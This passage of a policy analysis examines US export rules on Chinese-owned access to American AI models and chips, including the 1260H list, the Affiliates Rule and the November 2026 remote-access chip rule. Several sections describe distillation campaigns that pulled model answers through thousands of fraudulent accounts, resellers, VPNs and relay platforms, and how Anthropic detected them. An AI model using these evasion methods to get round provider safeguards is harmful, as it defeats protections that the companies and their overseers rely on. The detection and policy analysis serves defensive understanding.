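The US government withdrew its order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable on June 30. The limits on GPT-5.6 came from an arrangement between OpenAI and officials, and no published rule required them. But some outlets covering the investigation, including The Next Web and Il Sole 24 Ore, also reported that US rules still restricted all three models.

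### What the 1260H list does

In 2021 Congress asked the Defense Department to list Chinese companies that contribute to the country's defense industry or that its military or security forces control. The list now has 188 entries, from state-owned arms makers to the robotics company Unitree, according to *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026). The Pentagon announced Alibaba's listing on June 8. Beijing protested and two weeks later announced sanctions on ten American companies with military business.

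The list mainly affects the Pentagon's own purchasing. It restricts contracts with listed companies and, from 2027, purchases of their products through third parties, but it imposes no formal sanctions (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). A defense contractor may therefore have to remove a listed company's parts from what it supplies to the Pentagon, but OpenAI can still sell that company a subscription.

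A listing can also do damage in other ways. Alibaba told the court that it was losing backers in the United States. Investors and business partners may also take the label as a warning, and an American AI company could decide on its own to refuse a listed customer to avoid bad publicity.

The Entity List, by contrast, restricts what others may send to a listed company. It applies even to sellers that have no dealings with the Pentagon, but none of the three groups appears to be on it.

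Officials have talked about using the stronger Entity List. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that for covert, industrial-scale distillation, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) says that listing Chinese AI developers would effectively cut off US access without a license. That is probably true for chips and other goods, but Treasury sanctions would be the more serious threat to an API account because they can prohibit the service itself.

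### Alibaba's challenge to its listing

Alibaba sued the Defense Department in federal court in San Jose, California, in June. It argued that the listing had no basis in fact or law and that the Pentagon's process was unfair. It denies any military ties and says its products are for retail, logistics and business computing.

The Pentagon argues, in part, that Alibaba contributes to China's defense industry through an affiliation with the country's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba replies that the ministry is only its regulator. McCarthy (2026), in *Alibaba’s U.S. Blacklisting Remains in Effect*, considers Alibaba's suit almost certain to fail. He argues that Chinese law obliges the company to help the state gather intelligence whoever regulates it, and that American judges leave decisions like the blacklisting to the executive branch.

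Judges usually defer on national security, but McCarthy seems overconfident after two rulings in August. A federal court temporarily blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers. An appeals court saw merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that the unclassified record did not show that it contributed to China's defense industry, and told the lower court to reconsider. McCarthy's point about intelligence would also apply to every company in China, so it can't explain why Alibaba in particular belongs on a list of 188.

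So far Alibaba has won only on the side issue of lobbying. A law that took effect around the end of June bars the Pentagon from working with companies whose lobbyists also represent a listed company. Washington's lobbying firms rushed to drop Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). The judge gave the company temporary relief in early July, and on October 26 she issued a preliminary injunction against enforcing the ban over lobbying for Alibaba.

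The injunction left the listing in place, although some coverage gave the impression that it had been suspended. Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026) reports that the court will decide on the listing separately. Alibaba was still on the list in late November. The final ruling will matter to Alibaba's reputation and to its American investors, but neither outcome will change whether OpenAI may lawfully serve the subsidiary in Singapore.

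### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 29, 2025, suppliers could usually ship to a listed company's subsidiary without a license. BIS tried to end this with the Affiliates Rule, an export control rule based on ownership.

Under the rule, any company that listed organizations own at least 50 percent of faces the same restrictions as its owners. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the ownership can be direct or indirect, and the stakes of several listed owners count together. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a Singapore firm and another owns 20 percent, the total is

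30 + 20 = 50 percent,

and suppliers must treat the firm as if it were listed. Anthropic's ownership rule would not exclude the same firm on its shares alone, because it requires more than 50 percent.

The Affiliates Rule also counts stakes held by companies that are restricted only because of who owns them. If a listed Hangzhou group owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, and the holding company owns 60 percent of a Malaysian software company, the rule counts the holding company's whole stake and so covers the software company too.

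BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. BIS estimated that the suspension would save exporters 245 license applications in a year. This small figure leaves out sales that suppliers would have abandoned rather than apply for a license, and the work of finding out who owns each customer.

The Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically on November 10, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its suspension to January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The notice gives no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce. On November 9, China's commerce ministry announced a matching step, extending the suspension of its export controls on 16 American organizations by two months. The ministry said this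 followed from the eighth round of trade talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will return in January.

The rule would not have covered the July sales even if it had been in force. It extends existing export restrictions on owners, chiefly those on the Entity List, to their subsidiaries. The 1260H list does not impose export restrictions, so a group that is only on that list has no license requirement that the rule could extend to its subsidiaries.

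### One subsidiary, five tests

Suppose the example group, which has its headquarters in China and a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore, is on the 1260H list but not the Entity List. The subsidiary opens an OpenAI API account in its own name, pays from a Singapore bank account and uses a general model to write software for an online shop.

The subsidiary is in Singapore, a country OpenAI supports, so it passes OpenAI's location test. It would break OpenAI's rules if it let programmers at headquarters use the account from China. US law has no location test for this kind of online use.

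The parent is on the 1260H list, which limits what the Pentagon may buy from it and does not restrict this purchase. Neither company is on the Entity List. If the Commerce Department added the parent, the listing would not cover the subsidiary, because the subsidiary is a separate company and the Affiliates Rule is suspended.

The subsidiary is 100 percent Chinese-owned, so any rule in force against Chinese-owned companies would cover it. The Affiliates Rule does not apply, both because it is suspended and because the parent is not on the Entity List. The Treasury's 50 percent rule applies only to companies whose owners are under blocking sanctions, and the parent is not. Anthropic would refuse the subsidiary because of its ownership, but OpenAI and Google have no such rule.

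If the subsidiary's parent were on the Entity List and the Affiliates Rule were back in force, OpenAI would generally need a license to send the subsidiary any item covered by the EAR, such as a controlled program or a file of private weights. But through the API, the subsidiary receives only answers to its questions. Unless an answer contained controlled technology, sending it would not require a license, regardless of the subsidiary's ownership or its parent's listing. An order on a named model, like the one in June, could change this if BIS's view of online use held up, but there is no known order of this kind on an OpenAI model.

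The result would be different if the subsidiary wanted advanced chips. Since November 19, BIS has required a license to ship them to Singapore, except to certain American-owned buyers. The requirement would apply even if the subsidiary were not on any list.

**Use.** Writing code for a shop is not weapons work or support for military intelligence. Even if the subsidiary secretly did such work, the license requirement would depend on what OpenAI knew. Sending the finished shop software to headquarters would not normally require a license. Using the model's answers to train a competing model, known as distillation, would break OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI could close the account, but no general export rule forbids it.

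The item test matters most for American policy. Even if Washington listed the parent, restored the Affiliates Rule and extended it to the 1260H list, the subsidiary could still lawfully use the model online. To stop this, the government would have to restrict the service or establish that using a model online is an export.

### Controls like those on chips, or monitoring

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden administration official, responded to the report by calling for stricter controls. He argued that export controls remain the main way to slow China's progress in AI. His proposed restrictions would cover only the most advanced models and would bar companies based in China from using them wherever they log in from, so a Singapore address would no longer give those companies access.

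Other critics called the sales a loophole. That fairly describes their effect, but the Biden administration had deliberately left online use unrestricted in its rule on model weights.

The comparison with chips supports McGuire in one respect, because a Chinese group can get around a country-based rule by buying chips or models through a subsidiary. BIS now requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever the subsidiary is registered. Beijing has also disregarded a company's move to Singapore. The AI company Manus moved its headquarters there in 2025 and sold itself to Meta for $2 billion, but Chinese authorities ordered the two to undo the deal because Manus still had operations in China, according to Ang.

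The comparison is weaker in another respect. A company that has sold a chip usually can't take it back or see what the buyer does with it, whereas an AI company handles every request and can close an account at any time. OpenAI bases its defense on this difference. The seller can also investigate an openly Chinese-owned customer by name, which it can't do when a customer uses a false identity.

The suspension of the Alibaba-linked users is evidence for both sides. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity, and the company suspended the users and told the government. But the users had access until then, and OpenAI has not said how many answers they collected. A developer can't take those answers back. Banning users doesn't reliably keep them out either, if Anthropic is right that Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach Claude despite Anthropic's ban.

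The defense would be easier to assess if OpenAI and Google published how many Chinese-owned customers they serve, how much those customers use their models, and how often monitoring leads to a suspension. Even then, a low number of suspensions could mean either that the customers behave well or that the monitoring misses most abuse.

In November US lawmakers asked Microsoft for a briefing on its reported talks with a larger potential buyer, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The Information had reported that Microsoft might let ByteDance use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026). In 2024 Microsoft was already serving businesses in mainland China from data centers outside the mainland, so ByteDance might not need a Singapore subsidiary.

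## 2026: how the limits are enforced and where they fail

The Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent bought American models under their own names. Other Chinese users hide who or where they are, and the AI companies are mostly responsible for finding them. Anthropic alone has closed tens of thousands of accounts that it linked to distillation, but some people behind such accounts had already collected millions of answers. The Chinese government also restricts access through its own rules on AI services.

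### Who enforces which rule

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google enforce their own terms. Their checks on location, payment and ownership stop people who make no effort to get around them. But users can get past a location check with a VPN, which makes a computer appear to be in another country, and an individual subscriber has no owners to look up. The companies therefore also monitor account activity. Anthropic reportedly demands government-issued ID from some accounts that look suspicious, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

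A cloud company that resells Claude has to apply Anthropic's terms to its own customers. It knows who pays the bill, while Anthropic may see little more than the requests. Enforcement then depends on how carefully the cloud company checks its customers, and it loses revenue whenever it turns one away.

BIS enforces export law and cannot punish anyone for breaking a company's terms. The US government's July 2026 accusation against the Chinese developer Moonshot illustrates the difference. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) reports that the government said Moonshot had covertly distilled an Anthropic model to build its Kimi K3 and had used banned Nvidia chips. Noqta (2026) identifies the Anthropic model as Fable and says Moonshot got access to the chips through Thailand.

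If the accusation about the chips is true, BIS can pursue whoever supplied them without a license. No general export rule forbids the distillation, so Anthropic's main remedy was to close the accounts. After this accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, which would give the government a way to punish distillation that it otherwise lacks.

### How Anthropic traced the first campaigns

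On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains how a seller detects such customers.

The three developers reached Claude through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and spread requests across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms. When Anthropic closes one account, the reseller replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

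A single request reveals very little. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business might send. The pattern appears when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations that target the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests.

Anthropic then compared internet addresses and the technical data sent with each request to work out who was behind the accounts. It says this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic discovered it. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

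Other companies have reported similar activity. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, and Google has documented attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models. All of these companies are unlikely to be mistaken about the practice.

The case against each named company is harder to judge because Anthropic did not publish the records behind its attributions. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai pointed out that Anthropic also used the announcement to argue for US chip controls. Anthropic therefore had a political as well as a commercial reason to stress the danger, though neither makes its account false.

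A seller can also find Chinese users while looking for other kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The users, who probably worked from China and connected through VPNs, had used the chatbot to write comments and draw cartoons attacking US technology policy and tariffs. OpenAI published the case in a report on influence operations, so the political content probably drew its attention. The company might never have noticed someone who connected from China in the same way to correct a spreadsheet.

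### Claude at Ant and ByteDance

In July the Financial Times reported that employees of two large Chinese companies were using Claude at work. Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, had given its staff corporate Claude accounts. They reached these accounts through Ant's internal network, which is connected to its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. ByteDance did not supply accounts, but this year it began reimbursing engineers for personal Claude subscriptions. Five ByteDance employees told the newspaper about the reimbursements and said the engineers connected through VPNs.

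Other Chinese companies reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries that bought it from cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure.

All of these practices breached Anthropic's terms, but according to Free Press Journal they broke neither US nor Chinese law. That is consistent with BIS's view of online use, but it may be wrong about Chinese law, because China restricts VPNs that lack state approval and police have occasionally fined people for using them.

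The two cases call for different checks. Ant's accounts belonged to a company, so Anthropic could in principle have looked up the Singapore entity and found its Chinese owner. ByteDance held no accounts. Anthropic saw only individual subscribers who appeared to be outside China, and a rule about ownership is of little use when employees buy their own subscriptions and claim them as expenses.

Anthropic responded by looking for subtler clues, such as the time zone set on a user's computer, and by targeting relay platforms. The time zone is less useful for checking a subscriber who claims to be in Singapore, where clocks show the same time as in Beijing, than one who claims to be in California. Anthropic told the newspaper that its detection systems keep changing and that it works with partners to ban accounts. It also acknowledged that its ban on Chinese-owned companies was hard to enforce,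 according to InternetUA.

These reports are better evidence of everyday use than anything the sellers have published, because they come partly from people inside the companies. But they cover only a few employers and do not include the number of employees who used Claude. An engineer who asks for help with ordinary code looks much like any other customer, so the number of such users in China is unknown and could be far larger than the number Anthropic has banned.

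### Counting the distillation campaigns

Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba involve much larger numbers than the February accusations. In a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the Senate banking committee, Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts. The letter covered April 22 to June 5 and blamed operators linked to Alibaba and its AI research division, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026).

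The figure of 25,000 comes from Anthropic and concerns Alibaba's alleged use of Claude. The Next Web reported it in the same article as OpenAI's separate suspension of Alibaba-linked API users in June. OpenAI does not appear to have said how many users it suspended. The figure is also different from February's 24,000 accounts, which Anthropic attributed to three other companies.

In September Anthropic reported more than 151 million exchanges between May and July that it attributed to Alibaba. They peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

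| Anthropic's disclosure in 2026 | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 23 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| February 23 | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| February 23 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Included above |
| June 10 | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | About 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
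| September 10 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The June figures show why such a campaign is hard to spot. Over 45 days, the average was

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day.

A programmer could easily reach that number in a morning, and many of the accounts may therefore have looked normal on their own. Anthropic had to notice that thousands of them were connected.

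The September figures look quite different. If 3,500 accounts produced all 151 million exchanges over the 92 days, each averaged about 470 a day, which suggests automated use. But the 3,500 may be only the accounts active at the peak. In that case, the total number of accounts over the three months could be much higher and would not conflict with the June letter.

The two Alibaba counts overlap from May 1 to June 5, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even if the September total includes everything in the June letter, it adds more than 120 million exchanges. Some of these may have taken place before June 5 without Anthropic having linked them to Alibaba. If most came later, the operators were sending about 2 million requests a day after Anthropic had identified the campaign and reported it to the Senate. Both explanations raise doubts about how quickly detection works.

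The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a developer learned. A programming job can take dozens of short exchanges, while one exchange can produce a long worked solution. DeepSeek's total was about 1 percent of February's total, but some of its requests had Claude grade answers. A developer can use such grades to guide a model's training, and they may be more useful than a much larger collection of routine code.

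The account numbers have a similar problem. When a reseller mixes a developer's requests with those of other customers, a fraudulent account may have served programmers who had nothing to do with distillation. Without knowing how Anthropic separated the two kinds of requests, one can't tell how many of the 24,000 accounts existed to serve the three developers.

### The September advisory

On September 8 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). The agencies said the companies had collected billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

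The advisory listed which American models each company had used. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports, for example, that Z.AI allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models. They also disputed DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million, saying it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

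An official advisory is stronger evidence than a company's blog post because intelligence agencies can draw on information that a seller does not have. But it is not fully independent of the sellers. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly promoted the investigation, and the agencies would have needed the sellers' records to know which accounts had collected what.

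The advisory's claim that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 can be checked against public dates. Anthropic sold Fable 5 from June 9 to 12 and again from July 1, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, so Moonshot had less than three weeks to collect answers and use them. That is too short to train a very large model from scratch, but it may be long enough for fine-tuning. According to Caixin Global, the advisory said the data was used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fable can't have been the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, whatever Moonshot took from earlier models.

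Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days after the advisory, mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos model, which fits the accusation against Moonshot. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that on September 30 OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale.

The extent of the Chinese state's involvement is unclear. According to CyberScoop, the agencies concluded from the scale of the campaigns that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. But they said only that the campaigns had taken place "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that officials had ordered or organized them.

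### The Chinese reply

Chinese officials have given two answers, the first of which is denial. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

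The second answer is that distillation is a standard technique. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had said this in talks with the United States in July, before the advisory came out.

This is correct as a description of the technique. Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American developers have also distilled Chinese models. When the American company Thinking Machines Lab launched its Inkling model in July, it said it had begun part of the training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Asia Times.

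The American complaint is mainly about permission, which the answer does not address. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K2.5, so Thinking Machines Lab could run the model without a false account. Anthropic forbids training on Claude's answers and does not sell to Chinese companies, and it says the distillers used fraudulent accounts to get around both rules. A Chinese official could fairly object that breaking a company's terms is a matter between businesses and hardly calls for sanctions, though that argument would be stronger if the distillers had bought their access openly.

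The two governments also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Settling the question would require examining the developers' training data, or training the same model with and without the American models' answers. The number of exchanges is not enough to settle it.

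Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that developers who depend on distillation may not keep up as American companies get better at stopping it (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). If Chinese companies rely mainly on distillation, their models should fall further behind once it becomes difficult. If their models keep pace, either distillation mattered less than U.S. officials thought or the new defenses do not work very well.

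### Anthropic's October safeguards

On October 12, Anthropic said new defenses had cut the amount of data distillers collect from Claude by about 90 to 99 percent. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) calls this early evidence.

The new measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the step-by-step working it produces before answering. Reasoning is especially valuable for training because it shows another model how to reach a result as well as the result itself. Anthropic said that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). That equals a reduction of 90 to 99 percent, so it is probably the same measurement as the headline figure. If so, the headline figure is about reasoning and does not show a similar fall in the collection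 of ordinary answers, such as finished code, which Claude has to give to any paying customer.

Anthropic can also measure only the extraction it detects, so its figures would fall whether distillers gave up or learned to avoid detection. This matters less for a safeguard that hides the model's reasoning from every user, because it also works on distillers Anthropic has not identified.

Even a 90 percent reduction in the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the total for the three campaigns that it called industrial-scale in February.

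According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, the safeguards wrongly flag legitimate use less than 0.1 percent of the time. Whether that is low enough depends on how rare distillers are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller has 10 million accounts, that 10,000 of them belong to distillers, and that the system catches 90 percent of these. If the error rate applies to accounts, it flags

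0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000 distillers and

0.001 × 9,990,000 = 9,990 legitimate customers.

More than half of the flagged accounts would then belong to innocent people, even though the system wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of legitimate customers.

Such mistakes do limited harm if a customer only sees less of Claude's reasoning or can appeal against a ban. They would do more harm under one recommendation in the September advisory, where the three agencies suggested that sellers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This could spoil the collected data and would not alert the distiller to open new accounts. But as The Next Web objected, a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

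Anthropic gave Zhipu as its example of the danger. It said Zhipu had distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3, and it had warned in September that GLM-5.3 rivaled Claude Mythos at hacking. The US government added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025. If Anthropic is right, the listing did not keep Zhipu away from American models. That would be expected, because the listing restricts the shipping of items.

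### Restrictions on the Chinese side

A programmer in Shanghai who tries to open ChatGPT meets two independent obstacles. OpenAI refuses connections from mainland China, and China's own internet filters block the site, as they block most of Google's services.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI are also an obstacle to offering American models lawfully to the public there. A provider must pass the security assessment, may have to register its system, and must ensure that the answers comply with Chinese content rules. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is publicly known to have completed this process. Even if Anthropic lifted its own ban on China, it would still have to meet these requirements before opening Claude to the Chinese public.

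The content rules also affect Chinese developers. Some of the requests that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek had Claude write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to use these replies to train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

The measures cover only services to the public, which leaves relay platforms in a much weaker legal position than their customers. Their operators make foreign models available to people in China, usually without registration. In the summer of 2026, around the time the Ministry of State Security warned about relay platforms, Chinese police questioned operators. This suggests that officials are paying more attention to the resellers than to the programmers who use them, but questioning falls short of prosecution and does not show that Beijing has decided to close every relay platform.

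The Chinese authorities and Anthropic both object to relay platforms, but for different reasons. Beijing worries mainly that a platform's operator can read everything that passes through it, including customers' unpublished code and business records, which then travel abroad. Anthropic is more concerned that an operator could store the model's answers and sell them to an AI developer as training data. Even a customer who only wants help with a program might then unknowingly contribute to distillation.

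If both sides keep up the pressure, individual programmers and small companies will probably lose access first, because many have no other way to reach the models. Large companies can still use their Singapore subsidiaries to buy openly from OpenAI or Google.

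## November 2026: the rule on renting advanced chips

Chinese companies also rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centers and use them remotely. On November 19, 2026, BIS began requiring licenses for much of this rental business. The rule is about computing power. It probably doesn't affect most Chinese-owned customers of OpenAI or Google, but its wording leaves some doubt about the largest ones.

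### What needs a license

US law already required a license to ship advanced AI chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. But a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese company, because BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power is not an export. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips on to China.

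Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a license to send a chip if it knows the chip is going to a data center that will give a Chinese company "direct or indirect access" to a significant amount of computing power, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau, or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The bureau will decide applications case by case. The document calls the chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence", but they are ordinary AI chips.

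The rule regulates the movement of a chip or a change in its use, so AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) overstates its reach in describing it as treating remote access to chips as an export. Suppose a data center in Malaysia bought chips to serve local banks and later signs up a company from Hangzhou. The chips stay where they are, but the operator now needs a license, because export law counts a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export. Export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain a small share of American parts, but this rule has no such exemption.

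BIS therefore has a stronger legal basis than it had in June, because the chips in Malaysia are controlled items that have left the United States, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers received only answers from its models.

### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

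989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

and a data center reaches the threshold at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

With Nvidia's newer B200, rated at roughly 36,000, it takes only about 333.

Training a leading model from scratch takes far more than 760 H100s. If they run at 40 percent of their rated speed, a reasonable assumption for training, they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, they would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in BIS's 2025 control on model weights.

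Fine-tuning takes much less computation. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of another model's answers requires about 6 × 10²² operations, which the same chips could finish in a little over two days. A Chinese developer that distills an American model could therefore do the fine-tuning on rented chips without reaching the threshold.

BIS adds together the chips in "linked data centers", which share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a single system. If an operator provides a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Singapore, each site is at about 6.3 million. If the sites are linked, the combined total is 12.6 million and the operator needs a license. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

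A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators, and each data center would stay below the threshold if nothing linked them. This gap matters more for running models than for training them, because answering users' questions is easy to divide among sites, while training one large model across them is slow and difficult.

The license requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show an online shopper or a social media user. ByteDance, for example, could presumably rent thousands of chips abroad to select videos for TikTok. BIS considers such systems less of a security threat, but the same chips can train a language model, and an operator may struggle to tell what its customer is using them for.

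### Existing services and five more countries

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS's main leverage over chips already exported is the operator's need for more.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to be passed on to others. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company's data center in Singapore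 must still comply with section 744.24 if it rents enough computing power to a Chinese group.

### Customers who buy only answers

When a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary sends a question to an American model, the model runs on advanced chips to answer it. BIS's explanation of the rule doesn't make clear whether the company selling access to the model is then supplying computing power to the subsidiary.

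On the narrow reading, the rule does not cover API use. Someone who rents chips decides what they do and can use them to train a model, while someone who buys a model's answers can do neither. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the restrictions will undermine the ability of Chinese companies "to train advanced SI models". *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. That comparison fits a customer who would otherwise have bought the chips. BIS also deliberately left API use unrestricted in January 2025 and would probably announce a reversal.

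The broad reading relies on the words "indirect" and "to or for". A seller that runs a model to answer a Chinese company's questions is arguably using computing power for that company. BIS also says it is concerned with "training or running" advanced models, and the dangers it lists include cyber-espionage and disinformation, which a customer could carry out with someone else's model. The exception for recommender systems confirms that the rule covers running a system as well as training one, but it is weak evidence that the rule covers buying answers, because a company that rents chips for its recommender runs its own system on them.

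Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, finds that the rule does not "entirely upend" BIS's older opinions about remote use but materially narrows what they allow.

The narrow reading is more convincing for ordinary accounts, partly because the threshold makes little sense for them. API customers share chips, and each request uses a few of them briefly. If every chip that might handle a request counted, a subsidiary that sent one request a day would have "access" to a whole data center, but if only the customer's actual share counted, hardly anyone would reach the threshold of 12,000,000.

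Even the distillation that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba might have fallen short. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each exchange occupied one H100 for ten seconds. The campaign would then have used

3,000,000 × 10 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 350 chips

on average that day, less than half the threshold. It would have reached the threshold at about 22 seconds per exchange.

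The broad reading is more plausible when a customer reserves capacity. Cloud companies let large customers pay for a fixed amount of computing power to run a particular model, so that other users' requests don't slow theirs down. If ByteDance reserved the equivalent of 1,000 H100s in Singapore to run an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure, the deal would resemble chip rental, even though ByteDance could not run its own programs on the chips. Microsoft would be wise to ask BIS before signing.

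On either reading, section 744.24 does not apply to chips in the United States, because they have never been exported. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that Chinese companies may even build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. An American AI company worried about the broad reading could run its models for Chinese-owned customers on servers in the United States.

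The table applies the rule to a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary. It leaves out the separate license for shipping chips to the five countries.

| What the subsidiary buys | Where the chips are | Does the supplier need a license under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s to train its own model | Malaysia | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s for a shopping recommender | Malaysia | No |
| 400 H100s to train its own model | Malaysia | No, unless other computing power counts toward the total |
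| 1,000 H100s to train its own model | United States | No |
| Answers through an ordinary API account | United States | No |
| Answers through an ordinary API account | Singapore | Probably not |
| Answers from a model on the equivalent of 1,000 reserved H100s | Singapore | Unclear |

### The end of the control on model weights

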